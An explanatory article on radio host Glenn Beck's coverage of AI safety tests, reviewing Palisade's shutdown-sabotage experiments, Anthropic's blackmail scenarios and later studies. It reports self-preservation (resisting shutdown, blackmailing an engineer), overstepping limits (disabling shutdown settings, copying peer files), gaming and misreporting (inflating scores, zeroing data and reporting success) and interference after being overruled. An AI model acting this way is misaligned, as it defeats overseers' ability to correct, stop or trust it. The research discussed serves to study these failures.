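# Glenn Beck on reports of AI models deceiving, blackmailing and resisting shutdown

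## Who Glenn Beck is and what he told his audience

Glenn Beck, born in 1964, is an American conservative radio host and political commentator who co-founded Blaze Media, a news and opinion company in Irving, Texas. In 2025, Beck and his outlets told their audience about AI models that had sabotaged their own shutdown or blackmailed an engineer in a fictional office. The models did this in safety tests, in which researchers put a model in an artificial situation to see what it would do. Beck took the reports as signs that people may lose control of AI, and he has discussed the subject many times since.

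### Beck, his audience and his AI products

Beck's radio programme airs live on weekday mornings. The station NewsRadio 1000 KTOK says in a promotional biography, *The Glenn Beck Program*, that the programme has over 400 outlets and ranks third among national radio talk programmes in America. Both figures may be old, since the programme gained its 400th station in 2010 and a trade magazine ranked it third in 2009. Edison Research, an audience-measurement firm, has more recent data on podcast audience growth. Beck's weekly US audience grew by 11% between the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with 115% for The Megyn Kelly Show, according to Radio Online's *Conservative Podcasts See Significant Audience Growth*.

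Beck was already interested in AI, and familiar with the idea that it might take over, when the shutdown experiment made the news. On the February 2, 2026 edition of The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program*, he told listeners that he had been studying AI, and warning about it, since the 1990s. In The Glenn Beck Podcast's *Elon Musk Adviser* (2024), he interviewed Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and advises Elon Musk's company xAI. Hendrycks predicted superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, within the decade. They also discussed a "handoff" of control over society from humans to machines, and Hendrycks argued that natural selection favours AI over people.

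He also sells AI. George AI is a chatbot with the face of George Washington that draws on Beck's collection of founding-era documents, including thousands of sermons. Beck says an "electric fence" keeps out other information, so it won't invent things as other chatbots do. The critic who reviewed the preview for The New Republic, in *The Reason Why Glenn Beck Made a Weird AI George Washington*, wrote that Washington sounded exactly like Beck. George AI is part of The Torch, a platform with a launch date of January 5, 2026. Beck was selling memberships for $10 a month that February. A sister product, Glenn AI, uses a library of what Beck has said over 30 years. Beck therefore has a commercial interest in the idea that AI is safe when someone trustworthy controls what goes into it, though this doesn't make his warnings insincere.

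### Terms

An AI model is a trained system, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, that produces text and can also act if a developer connects it to tools. An AI agent is a model working on a multi-step task with tools such as email or a command line. Beck explained the difference well in February 2026, comparing it to asking for directions versus handing over your car keys. His guest Harlan Stewart, an AI researcher, described the mechanism on the February 6 edition of The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026). Some of the text that a question-answering model writes can call a function, such as a web search, and another function can then prompt the model again. This creates a loop that can keep running without a person in it.

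A model can behave differently when given the same instructions again, so researchers repeat their tests and report how often a behaviour occurred as a share of runs, or complete trials. Developers describe many of their own tests in a system card, the report on abilities and safety that they publish with a new model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 was 120 pages long, according to Fortune (2025).

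Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. When a model tampers with a shutdown script during a test, the researchers have not lost control, because they can still turn off the computer. Beck's broadcasts move quickly from this kind of tampering to loss of control.

### The "quiet detonation" broadcast

Beck gave his main account of the shutdown story in a radio segment, where he told listeners that they were living through a "quiet detonation", with no mushroom cloud and no sirens. The transcript, The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*, has no air date. Beck says in it that the story "just broke today", and he later placed the experiment in May 2025. BlazeTV's staff published their write-up, Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck warns of AI’s ‘quiet detonation’* (2025), on Monday, June 2. Beck opens the segment with things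 that happened "this weekend", so it probably aired early in the week of May 26, though it may have aired on June 2.

Beck starts with a 2016 match of the board game Go, in which an AI played a move that he says nobody had considered in 2,500 years of play. The AI was AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, and its opponent was the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Beck calls the move "alien genius" and says that the earth shifted under everybody's feet while hardly anyone noticed.

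Beck then discusses a TED talk he had watched over the weekend by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Beck says Schmidt thinks the AI revolution is underhyped and would immediately unplug AI systems that began talking to one another in a language nobody understands. Beck approves, then asks what happens if the data centre is the size of a city, or runs the stock market or the country's defences.

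Beck then introduces the shutdown story as a "reality check" for anyone who thinks he is talking about science fiction. He credits The Independent, the British newspaper, and reads out a report that o3 had rewritten a script to avoid being switched off. The order affects how listeners take the story, because they have just heard that the remedy is to pull the plug.

Beck first says, half-jokingly, "I think it's learned from us, gang." He then argues that people have said God does not exist, and that their creation may do the same to them and kill its creator. This is his most extreme claim in the segment. Nothing in the story he had just read involved killing anyone, and he draws the idea entirely from the analogy with humanity's treatment of God.

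After discussing rivalry with China, Beck turns to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each generation speeds up the next. Here he describes what he calls the tower of Babel in reverse. In Genesis, God stops the building of a tower by confusing the builders' language so that they cannot understand one another. In Beck's version, the builders are machines that understand each other in languages their human makers cannot follow, and people are afraid to unplug what they cannot understand.

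He then plays a short film, generated entirely with Google's new video tool, in which newsreaders and panicking citizens respond to an alien arrival. He also worries that a civilisation cannot last once people stop trusting their own eyes and ears.

Late in the segment, Beck reassures his audience that AI is a tool and that people will be okay if it is in the right hands, its programming is transparent and its sources are secure. He adds that he does not trust anybody at OpenAI's level to do this for him. Earlier in the segment, he had mentioned that two teams in two hemispheres were working around the clock on an AI project of his own. Given the later pitch for George AI, the passage sounds partly like advance notice of a product.

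Beck then relays what Grok, xAI's chatbot, wrote for someone he had heard that weekend who had asked it for help with a speech. Grok wrote that a machine cannot love or repent, and that the age of men will end within our lifetime "if we surrender to this". The transcript does not mark where Grok's words end and Beck's resume, so it is unclear whose forecast comes next, that machines could begin to improve themselves within 12 months. It is close to one Beck had made earlier in the segment. The segment ends with a clip of Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, quoting Elon Musk as not looking forward to being a house cat. Beck says, "That's what's coming." Quoting the line about the tool as Beck's conclusion therefore makes the broadcast seem calmer than it was.

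The headline distorts it in the other direction. On the iHeart station site that carries the transcript, the segment is headlined "Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators" and is introduced with the question of whether the newest ChatGPT model is rebelling. Beck never uses any form of the word on air. The headline is about the present and implies a motive, whereas his line about a creation killing its creator is a conjecture about the future. Still, the headline has some basis in the segment, since a listener who heard about a disobedient model and then about creatures that turn on their makers could easily have thought of the word unprompted.

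### Later statements

Beck's main statements and interviews on the subject after that broadcast are these:

- July 12, 2025: he likens xAI's new model Grok 4 to "an alien life form", in Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025).
- October 2025: interviewing the physicist Max Tegmark in *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, he backs a petition against superintelligence and warns of technology that becomes a master.
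- February 2, 2026: he retells the shutdown test on The Glenn Beck Program, but says that today's threat is "delegation without wisdom".
- February 6, 2026: he tells Stewart on The Glenn Beck Program that the model's scheming to avoid shutdown is "terrifying".
- February 11, 2026: he reports a safety researcher's resignation on The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026).
- March 27, 2026: he hosts Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, to discuss a documentary about AI on The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026).
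- June 27, 2026: he urges young people not to give in to despair over AI, in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck to young Americans* (2026).
- August 4, 2026: he says the AI singularity has arrived, in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026).
- October 4, 2026: he compares AI to Babel and to the Watchers, the angels who teach humans forbidden skills in the Book of Enoch, in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck spots a chilling pattern in AI* (2026).

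The February 2 monologue is the most careful of these. It was prompted by Moltbook, a site where AI agents posted messages to one another, some of them about freedom and autonomy. Beck disagreed with the many people who took the posts as signs of an awakening. "Language is the cheapest thing that intelligence can fake," he said, and models that learned from human writing will naturally sound as if they want what humans want. He proposed judging an AI by what it does, especially when the action requires it to give something up. He said that an agent, like a fire, can do harm without being conscious, and he saw the danger in people handing their decisions to systems they do not understand. "That threat is not rebellion," he told listeners. The broadcast with "rebellion" in its headline had aired about eight months earlier.

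In the same monologue, Beck thought the singularity was still some way off. But in August, after OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast that we are now in it, Beck agreed, saying "We are there." He explained the term through black holes, as the point past which a ship cannot reverse its engines. He advised that the United States should make sure China does not control the outcome, and that towns should bargain hard with companies that want to build data centres, over issues such as property tax and electricity bills.

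The Blaze summary of the Grok 4 segment is also among the documents of a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing. It repeats a claim that the model scores 100% on any test in any field. That cannot be right, because the same summary gives the model's score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of progress towards human-level AI, as 16.2%.

### How far the records can be trusted

Beck's programme publishes a rush transcript of the "quiet detonation" segment, with a warning that it may contain errors. It spells Schmidt as "Schmitt" and o3 as "'03", and it has "broken or sirens" where Blaze Media's version includes the missing word, "windows". Apart from slips like these, the passages that appear in both texts agree closely. The transcript is therefore good evidence of what Beck said in each sentence, but weaker evidence for any single name or number.

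The Blaze write-ups need more caution. They appear under the byline "BlazeTV Staff", and the framing is the staff's own. The staff wrote that AI is developing "a seeming mind of its own", which Beck did not say in the segment. They also quoted Schmidt as saying that people are not ready, morally or intellectually, but in the transcript that sentence is Beck's retelling of the TED talk, so the wording may not be Schmidt's. They left out both the most alarming line, about the creation that kills its creator, and the most reassuring one, that AI is a tool. These staff summaries are the main written source for several of the later statements, including those of August and October 2026.

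Machine transcripts of the February 2026 episodes are available on StationLM, an outside site. They have no speaker labels, so readers must work out from context who is talking in an interview, and the software gets names wrong ("opening eyes" for OpenAI). Long stretches of monologue are still clear enough to follow. The site's automatic summaries are less reliable. In the February 11 episode, Beck reports that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has resigned, and he attributes Sharma's work on Claude to Google. He then introduces a warning about the speed of AI and describes its author as an AI founder and investor, which does not fit Sharma. It seems that Beck confused two people or that the podcast edit cut the transition between them. The site's summary of this episode of The Glenn Beck Program credits the whole warning to Sharma, including a forecast that half of entry-level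 white-collar jobs will disappear within five years.

That episode is also the only one of these transcripts in which Beck himself names Claude, and he does not mention blackmail in it. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, had reported the blackmail story for Fortune on May 23, before Beck recorded the "quiet detonation" segment, but he spoke only about o3 that day. He may well have discussed the story on another day. He broadcasts for three hours every weekday, and the episodes in StationLM's index, *AI Intelligence*, run only from January 26 to February 6, 2026, so a segment from the summer of 2025 could easily be missing.

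## The shutdown experiment and Beck's account of it

The story Beck read out came from Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI agents for behaviour that could threaten human control. In May 2025, Palisade announced that some of OpenAI's models had sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. Palisade published a fuller account, *Shutdown resistance*, in July.

### The test

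In each run, a model had access to a computer and a list of simple maths problems, which it fetched one at a time with a command. After the third problem, the model saw a notice that asking for another would trigger a script to shut down the computer. If it asked anyway and let the script run, the run ended with the problems unfinished. The researchers counted it as sabotage if the model altered or disabled the script and carried on.

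With no instruction about how to react to the notice, o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. The researchers then repeated the test with an added instruction, "allow yourself to be shut down". According to press reports in May, o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs with this instruction, codex-mini (an OpenAI model for programming) in 12, and o4-mini (a smaller relative of o3) in 1. In Palisade's July account, too, only three models disobeyed the instruction, all of them from OpenAI.

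Other companies' models did better. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run that included the instruction. xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never resisted, with or without it. Claude Opus 4 is the model from the blackmail story, so how alarming a model looked could depend on the test.

Retellings of the story should distinguish between the two o3 figures, because o3 disobeyed an instruction to allow the shutdown only in the 7 runs. In the 79 runs, it also prevented the shutdown, but it had not been told to allow it.

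### Clearer instructions and more models

Some readers of the May results objected that Palisade had given the models conflicting orders, since a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish its problems. Palisade responded with four new prompts, each more forceful about which order took priority. In the last, Palisade told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority "over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's models often still disabled the script. Codex-mini did so in 47% of runs when told to allow the shutdown even with the task incomplete.

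Codex-mini's rate rose from 12% after Palisade made the instruction clearer, but Palisade had also changed other parts of the set-up. The largest effect came from moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to give developers' instructions priority over users', so this move should have made the models more likely to comply. Palisade had no explanation for the result.

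Palisade also looked for signs of a survival motive. When the researchers replaced "yourself" with "the machine" in the instruction, o3 resisted less often, but the other models did not change. When they warned a model that the computer held its only copy and that it would "never run again", resistance rose substantially in every model tested. This could point to something like self-preservation, but Palisade thought the models had probably recognised such a dramatic warning as fiction. The models' own explanations are inconclusive. When asked afterwards, many admitted the sabotage and said they could not otherwise have finished the task, while a few claimed to have followed instructions they had broken.

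In September 2025, Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish extended the work to 13 models in a preprint, "Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models". A journal published it in 2026 as "Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs". Thorstad (2026) summarises the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a philosophical critique of arguments about shutdown and AI risk. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. Including the instruction in the user's message cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% after a further clarification, and 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

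Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives different figures, with the strictest wording raising Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test. Thorstad's numbers are for an instruction in the user's message, and Palisade had already found that instructions in the system prompt worked less well.

Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that one could read most of the results for the other 12 models as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair for the runs that included an instruction to comply. It is less convincing for the runs without one, because o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in about nine out of ten of those, and real users will often forget to give the instruction.

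### Survival or unfinished work

In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who study what happens inside AI models, published the main challenge to the view that the models were trying to survive. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they rebuilt the experiment and began with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose written reasoning they could read. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade had, counting a model as compliant only if its next step was to request another problem, which triggered the shutdown. If it saved its work first, they counted that as a failure.

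By this measure, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no advance instruction, and in 84% when the researchers had told it to allow a shutdown. In the remaining 16%, its reasoning always mentioned a need to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to put the shutdown above everything else and tell the model to keep asking for problems, compliance rose to 100%. It stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should have provoked a survival instinct if it had one. The same prompts eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. In another version, the shutdown order arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

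The last result is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive, because a model with such a wish would have resisted whether or not its work was finished. The prompt that produced 100% compliance changed both the priority of the shutdown and the explanation of how to comply, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Zero cases of resistance in 500 runs is also consistent with a true rate of around half a percent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accepted that resistance might reappear in a modified test or a larger sample.

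The main evidence on the other side is Palisade's four clearer prompts, which came out while the DeepMind team was still writing. The DeepMind team tried them in its version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than its own prompt. It concluded that the models were very sensitive to wording, and that neither group had strong evidence of self-preservation. Palisade reached a similar view. In an October 2025 update, which Live Science quoted, it said that ambiguous instructions and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation". It thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results, which may teach some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions carefully.

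The two groups therefore disagree more about how much a better prompt can fix than about what causes the behaviour. Both have some stake in the question, since Google makes Gemini and Palisade has used the shutdown finding in its fundraising.

Readers of the DeepMind post argued over whether the original instruction was ambiguous. One compared it to telling someone taking a maths quiz to give up their pen if anybody asks for it, and said hiding the pen would be a strange response. A defender of the post answered that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who hears that taking a key will end the game early may assume that avoiding this is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning offers some support for this view. In 89% of the runs where it had advance instructions and still failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the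 real challenge.

Another reader found little comfort in the absence of a survival instinct, because a model that works out that it can't finish a job if it is turned off has a reason to resist shutdown in almost any job. One of the post's authors replied that a model that resists only to finish its current task is much easier to control than one with a lasting goal of its own, because people can change its instructions.

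### Tests from 2026

Computer scientists at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses found that models would also protect other models. Kahn (2026) described the study for Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down*. The researchers put seven models in scenarios at a fictional company, where each had to grade another AI agent's work or manage the files that contained it. If the model did its job honestly, the other agent would be shut down. All seven protected their peers at significant rates by inflating scores, turning off shutdown settings or copying the other model's files to another server. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of runs when the peer was one it had worked well with. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task on the grounds that it was unethical.

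The study's results are harder to explain as models trying to finish a task. Dawn Song, who led the study, told Kahn that her prompts did not stress the importance of completing the assigned goal. Google DeepMind had reported earlier that March that models almost never schemed to save themselves once researchers removed such language. Song did not know what caused the behavior. Rogelberg (2026), also writing for Fortune in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes her team as suggesting a general aversion to harming others or "something resembling AI solidarity".

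A replication makes solidarity among AIs look unlikely. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* retested five of the models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, though Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this comparison protected the human about as much as the AI. They may be copying the way people cover for colleagues or applying their safety training too broadly.

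*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, came out in October. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks and tracked what each of seven recent models did next. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. Over 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

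The signature made a large difference. Without one, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23%. Some of this was probably reasonable suspicion, since a model that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

Confusion about who was asking explains only some of the failures. In the recordings of real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Models' reasons included unfinished work, as in Palisade's test. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly.

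These rates are much lower than o3's 79%, but the results are only roughly comparable. Biyani and colleagues measured whether a model stopped when told to, and in most failures on the standard programming benchmarks the model simply kept working. Their test had no shutdown script for a model to tamper with, so it cannot show whether newer models still engage in the kind of sabotage that Palisade saw.

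### Beck's version

Beck took his account from The Independent's *AI revolt* and read its opening almost word for word. *New ChatGPT model refused follow orders* (2025), from the liberal blog Crooks and Liars, quoted the same article on May 27, which is consistent with Beck's broadcast airing early that week. The blog's coverage also shows that the alarm was not limited to conservative media.

| What Beck told listeners | What Palisade did or found | Assessment |
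|---|---|---|
| The model "ignores basic instructions, to turn itself off" | o3 disobeyed an instruction to allow the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs | True of a small minority of runs |
| It sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to keep running | o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction | Accurate, but he gave no rate |
| The shutdown instruction came after the third maths problem | A warning came at that point | Nearly exact |
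| The tests revealed a "tendency for self-preservation" | Palisade could not establish the cause and later favoured a drive to finish tasks | The Independent's interpretation, and doubtful |
| The behaviour would be more concerning in AI that runs without human oversight | Palisade gave this warning | Accurate |
| o3 was the model most inclined to cheat at chess | Palisade found a larger effect with o3 than with o1 | Broadly supported |
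| AI has "learned from us" and may kill its creator | Palisade tested nothing of the kind | Beck's own addition |

Press coverage had attributed a self-preservation motive to o3 before Beck discussed the experiment. The Independent wrote that o3 had sabotaged commands "for its own self-preservation" and called the episode a revolt in its headline. The radio station's headline about a rebelling AI is nearly a paraphrase of The Independent's.

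Beck left out the rates and the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI that complied. Listeners could easily have concluded that every advanced AI behaves like this, or that o3 always does. The transcript also doesn't mention the explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, which is the most troubling part of the result and would have strengthened his case. Blaze Media's staff included it in their write-up of the segment.

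The May broadcast could not have mentioned the DeepMind explanation, which appeared in July. But by the time Beck returned to the experiment in February 2026, Palisade itself had said that it favoured an explanation based on training.

In the rush transcript of The Glenn Beck Program, Beck quotes Palisade as saying that it had caught o3 misbehaving before, when it "pitted against AI models, against a powerful chess engine". The models were playing the engine, not one another. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* supports the claim about o3. Palisade first set o1 against Stockfish, a strong chess program, and the model tried to win by changing the position on the board or disabling its opponent. Palisade later repeated the experiment with o3 and found a larger effect. The study that made the news that spring, however, concerned the earlier model. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025),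 Fortune's report of March 7, named OpenAI's o1-preview, and o3 was not yet on sale.

### The Stewart interview

Beck returned to the experiment on February 6, 2026, in his interview with Harlan Stewart on The Glenn Beck Program. They had been discussing Moltbook, the site for AI agents, and Stewart worried that people who found its posts silly would dismiss the whole idea of AI scheming. Beck then brought up Palisade. "The way it's scheming to not be turned off is terrifying," he said, and asked Stewart to explain.

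Stewart described the test briefly and accurately. He said that one of OpenAI's reasoning models had sabotaged an attempt to shut it down "in order to complete a task". Palisade considers this the most likely explanation, and the May broadcast had not included it. Neither man pointed out that it differs from a wish to stay alive.

He then raised the usual objection, that such experiments are unrealistic or that researchers set them up to produce the behaviour. He answered that in this one the researchers had specifically told the model to allow the shutdown, and it had done the opposite. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks Palisade coaxed the model into resisting, but a weaker one to Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who accepted that the behaviour was real and argued that the model had two orders it could not reconcile. Stewart also left out how rarely o3 had disobeyed in the original test,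 though he could have answered that point with the 47% for codex-mini, or with Grok 4.

"Scheming" is a questionable word for what Palisade observed. In AI safety it usually means that a model hides what it is doing to pursue a goal of its own. The models in the shutdown test were working on a goal the researchers had given them, and they often admitted what they had done when asked. The word fits the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study better, since some of those models behaved well only when they thought people were watching, but that study came out almost two months after the interview.

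Stewart expected more scheming as companies turn chatbots into agents that pursue goals. But he was calmer than his host about the systems of the time, which he did not think were "quite capable enough to pose real dangers to us". Palisade Research held the same view when it published its results in July 2025. Stewart worried that nobody knows at what point AI will become dangerous, and that people might not notice when it does.

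## The blackmail tests and Beck's account of them

Claude Opus 4 never resisted shutdown in Palisade's experiment, but it often tried to blackmail an engineer in a test by its developer, Anthropic. The test put the model in a simulated office and led it to expect that the engineer would replace it. Blaze Media reported a version of this result to Beck's audience. There is no known statement about it from Beck himself.

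### The test in the system card

Anthropic described the test in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4. The researchers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The system prompt also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

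The well-known 84% figure is the rate at which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in one version of the test, in which the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared the model's values. It attempted blackmail more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic did not give that rate. Earlier models also attempted blackmail in a noticeable share of runs, though less often than Opus 4.

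Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 84% of the time in a scenario that Anthropic had designed so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. The 84% rate therefore doesn't apply outside that restricted scenario, which is how Anthropic could also call such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model.

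Anthropic found little evidence of hidden goals or systematic deception in the model. Even when the model misbehaved to preserve itself, it nearly always described openly what it was doing, and the company saw no sign of the behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic concluded that its findings were not a major new risk, although a more capable model with more powerful tools could do more damage. The company was assessing its own product, which is a reason for some caution about its reassuring findings.

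Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was more worried. It tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. In some runs, the model left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic thought the results were largely, but not entirely, due to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. It says further training mostly fixed this problem before release.

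### The follow-up with 16 models

In June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where an AI agent harms the organisation it works for in order to reach a goal or avoid replacement. In a blog post about the study, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison highlighted Anthropic's point that the problem was not unique to its own models.

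In the main blackmail scenario, a model with the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness managed email for a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to wipe the model at 5 p.m. that day, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

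OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood this scenario, so the researchers adapted it for them. In the adapted version, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. The model that had alarmed Beck looked far safer than Claude Opus 4 in this test, the reverse of Palisade's result.

The study also had a more extreme scenario, in which the executive was trapped in a server room and running out of oxygen. The model could cancel the automatic alert that would have brought help, and most of the models canceled it in at least some runs. Anthropic called this set-up extremely contrived.

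In another variant, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This is evidence against the idea that unrealistic scenarios exaggerate the danger, since the model behaved worse when it seemed to take the scenario seriously. However, the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, not assigned by the researchers, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the gap.

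Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. It acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failing and doing harm. It had also put the important facts close together, which may have made blackmail seem the obvious way to use them.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

In July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a detailed criticism of this kind of research, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). It compared the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those projects caused great excitement until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed videos of his chimpanzee, Nim, and saw that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues worry that AI researchers do something similar when they write a scenario that pushes a model towards unethical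 behaviour and then report that behaviour as scheming.

They use the blackmail study as an example. Its scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as acknowledged in the study's supplementary materials. In their view, the results show that models can behave harmfully, but give little evidence of how inclined they are to do so, or how often it would happen in a less contrived situation.

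They also argue that much of the alarm comes from the cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver after learning that another is better. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity, but they think many scheming experiments have the same structure. They object to language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models. An actor's convincing improvisation as a gangster is no evidence of what the actor wants or will do offstage.

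These arguments are convincing against treating 84% or 96% as a forecast, but less convincing as reassurance. A model with access to a real email account could send a real blackmail message, whether or not it was playing a role. Summerfield and colleagues want more rigorous experiments because they think the risks deserve to be taken seriously.

The main reply to the criticism is that even rare failures matter at scale. If an agent handled ten million tasks a day and did something harmful in one in a million, there would be ten cases every day. A contrived test cannot establish whether the true rate is one in a million or zero, but it can reveal a kind of failure that developers should look for. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) make this case for their own simulations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, calling them "not real-world incidents" but early warnings that developers should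 study before giving agents more authority. Robert Kirk, a co-author, works at the institute that published the criticism.

Their study addresses some of the objections. It compares similar versions of each scenario, gives margins of error, and draws its main examples from runs in which the model did not say it suspected a test. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its manager had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one case it replaced the experiment's data with zeros, reported success, and admitted the change only when questioned directly. Only one of the 11 other models interfered secretly, and it did so once.

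The study does not settle the argument, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and had refined this scenario partly using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twelve of that model's 20 runs also included a statement that it might be in a test. The evidence shows that secret sabotage can happen more than once, but it is not good enough to rank the models or predict how they will behave at work.

### The cause, and the rates in newer models

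Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, explains where the company thinks the blackmail came from. The model might have picked up such behaviour in pre-training, when it learned to predict huge amounts of text, and later training had failed to remove it, or the later training might have accidentally rewarded it. Anthropic now thinks the first explanation is largely right. Nearly all of its safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, and the lessons did not carry over well to an agent with access to email.

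Gulf News reported in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Anthropic connected Claude's blackmail to stories about evil AI. If Anthropic is right, Beck's joke on The Glenn Beck Program that o3 had "learned from us" was a better guess about Claude's blackmail than the press's talk of a survival instinct.

Anthropic tried several remedies on experimental models:

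- Training a model on examples in which an AI simply declined to misbehave in similar scenarios cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.
- Rewriting those examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to 3%.
- Examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice worked equally well, with 28 times less data.
- Documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

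The last two remedies are the most informative because their training data did not resemble the blackmail test. They suggest that the behaviour depends on what a model has learned about how an AI should act, and that developers can change this.

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on this evaluation, meaning that none of them resorted to blackmail. This is a large improvement on 96%, but it is hard to know how much of it would hold outside the test. Willison quotes the Haiku 4.5 system card, in which Anthropic chose not to report full results for an expanded set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had often said that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. This was sensible, given how differently Claude Opus 4 had acted when it suspected a test.

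A low score can also result from narrow training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios of this type, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic accepts that its checks cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

### What Beck's audience heard

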